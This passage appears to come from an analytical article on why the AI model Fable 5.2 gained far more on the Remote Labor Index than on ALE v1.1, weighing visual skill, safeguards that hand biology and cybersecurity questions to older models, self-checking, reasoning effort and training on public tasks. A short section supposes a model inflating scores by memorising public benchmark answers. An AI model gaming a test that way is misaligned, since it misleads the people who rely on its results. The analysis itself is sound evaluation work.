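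Better design skills could produce both the large gain and the small one. If Fable 5.2 were 20 points better than Opus 5.5 at visual work and no better at anything else, it would pass about two more of the 11 visual media tasks in v1.1, which would raise its ALE score by 1.8 points. If all 16 engineering tasks benefited as well, it would pass about five more tasks in total and gain 4.4 points. The actual gain of 3.5 points falls between these estimates, but it amounts to only about four tasks, well within the margin of error, so the ALE result can't confirm the explanation.

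Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern earlier in the year. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Opus 4.8, yet passed slightly fewer tasks in ALE's first edition. That comparison is imperfect because the Center gave Fable 5 three times Opus 4.8's budget, though it did so because Fable 5 costs more to run, and Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of Fable 5 during the ALE test. The Fable models also don't always lead on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5.5.

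Anthropic's safeguards are another possible explanation. Fable 5.2 passes many questions about biology and cybersecurity to older Opus models, and a quarter of ALE v1.1's tasks are in health or the life sciences, compared with very few in the Remote Labor Index. Older models may therefore have done some of Fable 5.2's ALE tasks, and Fable 5.2 itself might be much better at them than Opus 5.5 without its score fully reflecting that.

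The way testers handle refusals has affected Fable models' scores before. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of outside tests when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. The effect was small on office work, where Fable 5 handed only 2% of GDPval-AA tasks to Opus 4.8, but ALE has more biology, which may lead to more refusals.

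The safeguards could hide part of Fable 5.2's gain on ALE, but probably not most of it. Fable 5.2 would have needed to pass about 20 more tasks to lead Opus 5.5 by 20 points there too. If Opus 5, the usual substitute for biology questions, handled all 31 health and life science tasks, it would have passed about ten, in line with its 32.2% on the first edition. Fable 5.2 would then have had to pass 30 of the 31 without the substitution to make up the difference. In practice, the safeguards would flag only some of these tasks, although they might also flag a few in computing or chemistry.

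Fable 5.2 may also be better at checking its work. Anthropic says the model verifies its own results and directs other agents to improve them in a loop, and Mazeika and colleagues suspected that unchecked work caused many of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index. But checking should also help on ALE, where agents often leave out a file or use the wrong format. If this were the main reason for the jump, the gain on ALE would probably have been larger than four tasks.

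More reasoning is unlikely to explain the difference, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index at "High" effort, while the scores for the other models generally use their highest setting. The budget and harness could still have differed.

### Training on similar work

A model that has trained on a benchmark's tasks should do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. ALE's leaderboard editions and GDPval-AA use public tasks, while nearly all of the Remote Labor Index is private. Fable 5.2's score jumped on the Remote Labor Index, so memorized answers probably don't explain the gain.

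The Remote Labor Index's published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, although Scale Labs says that only the 230 private projects count. If the ten public projects do count, a model that had memorized all of them would gain at most about four points.

Training on similar work is much harder to rule out. Sun and colleagues think agents' uneven results across ALE's fields partly reflect their training, which includes many more tasks close to programming than tasks from specialized professions. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". A developer could also train an agent on thousands of 3D models and animations without using any Remote Labor Index projects. The agent's score would rise because it had become better at that work, so this explanation is compatible with the one about visual skill.

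Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Remote Labor Index, where it has no published score, would help show whether practice on public tasks explains its results elsewhere. It is level with Opus 5.5 on both ALE v1.1 and GDPval-AA, whose tasks any developer can download. If it also matched Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, by completing about 21% of the projects, practice would be an unlikely explanation for its other scores. A much lower result would be harder to interpret, because Kimi might be worse at design.
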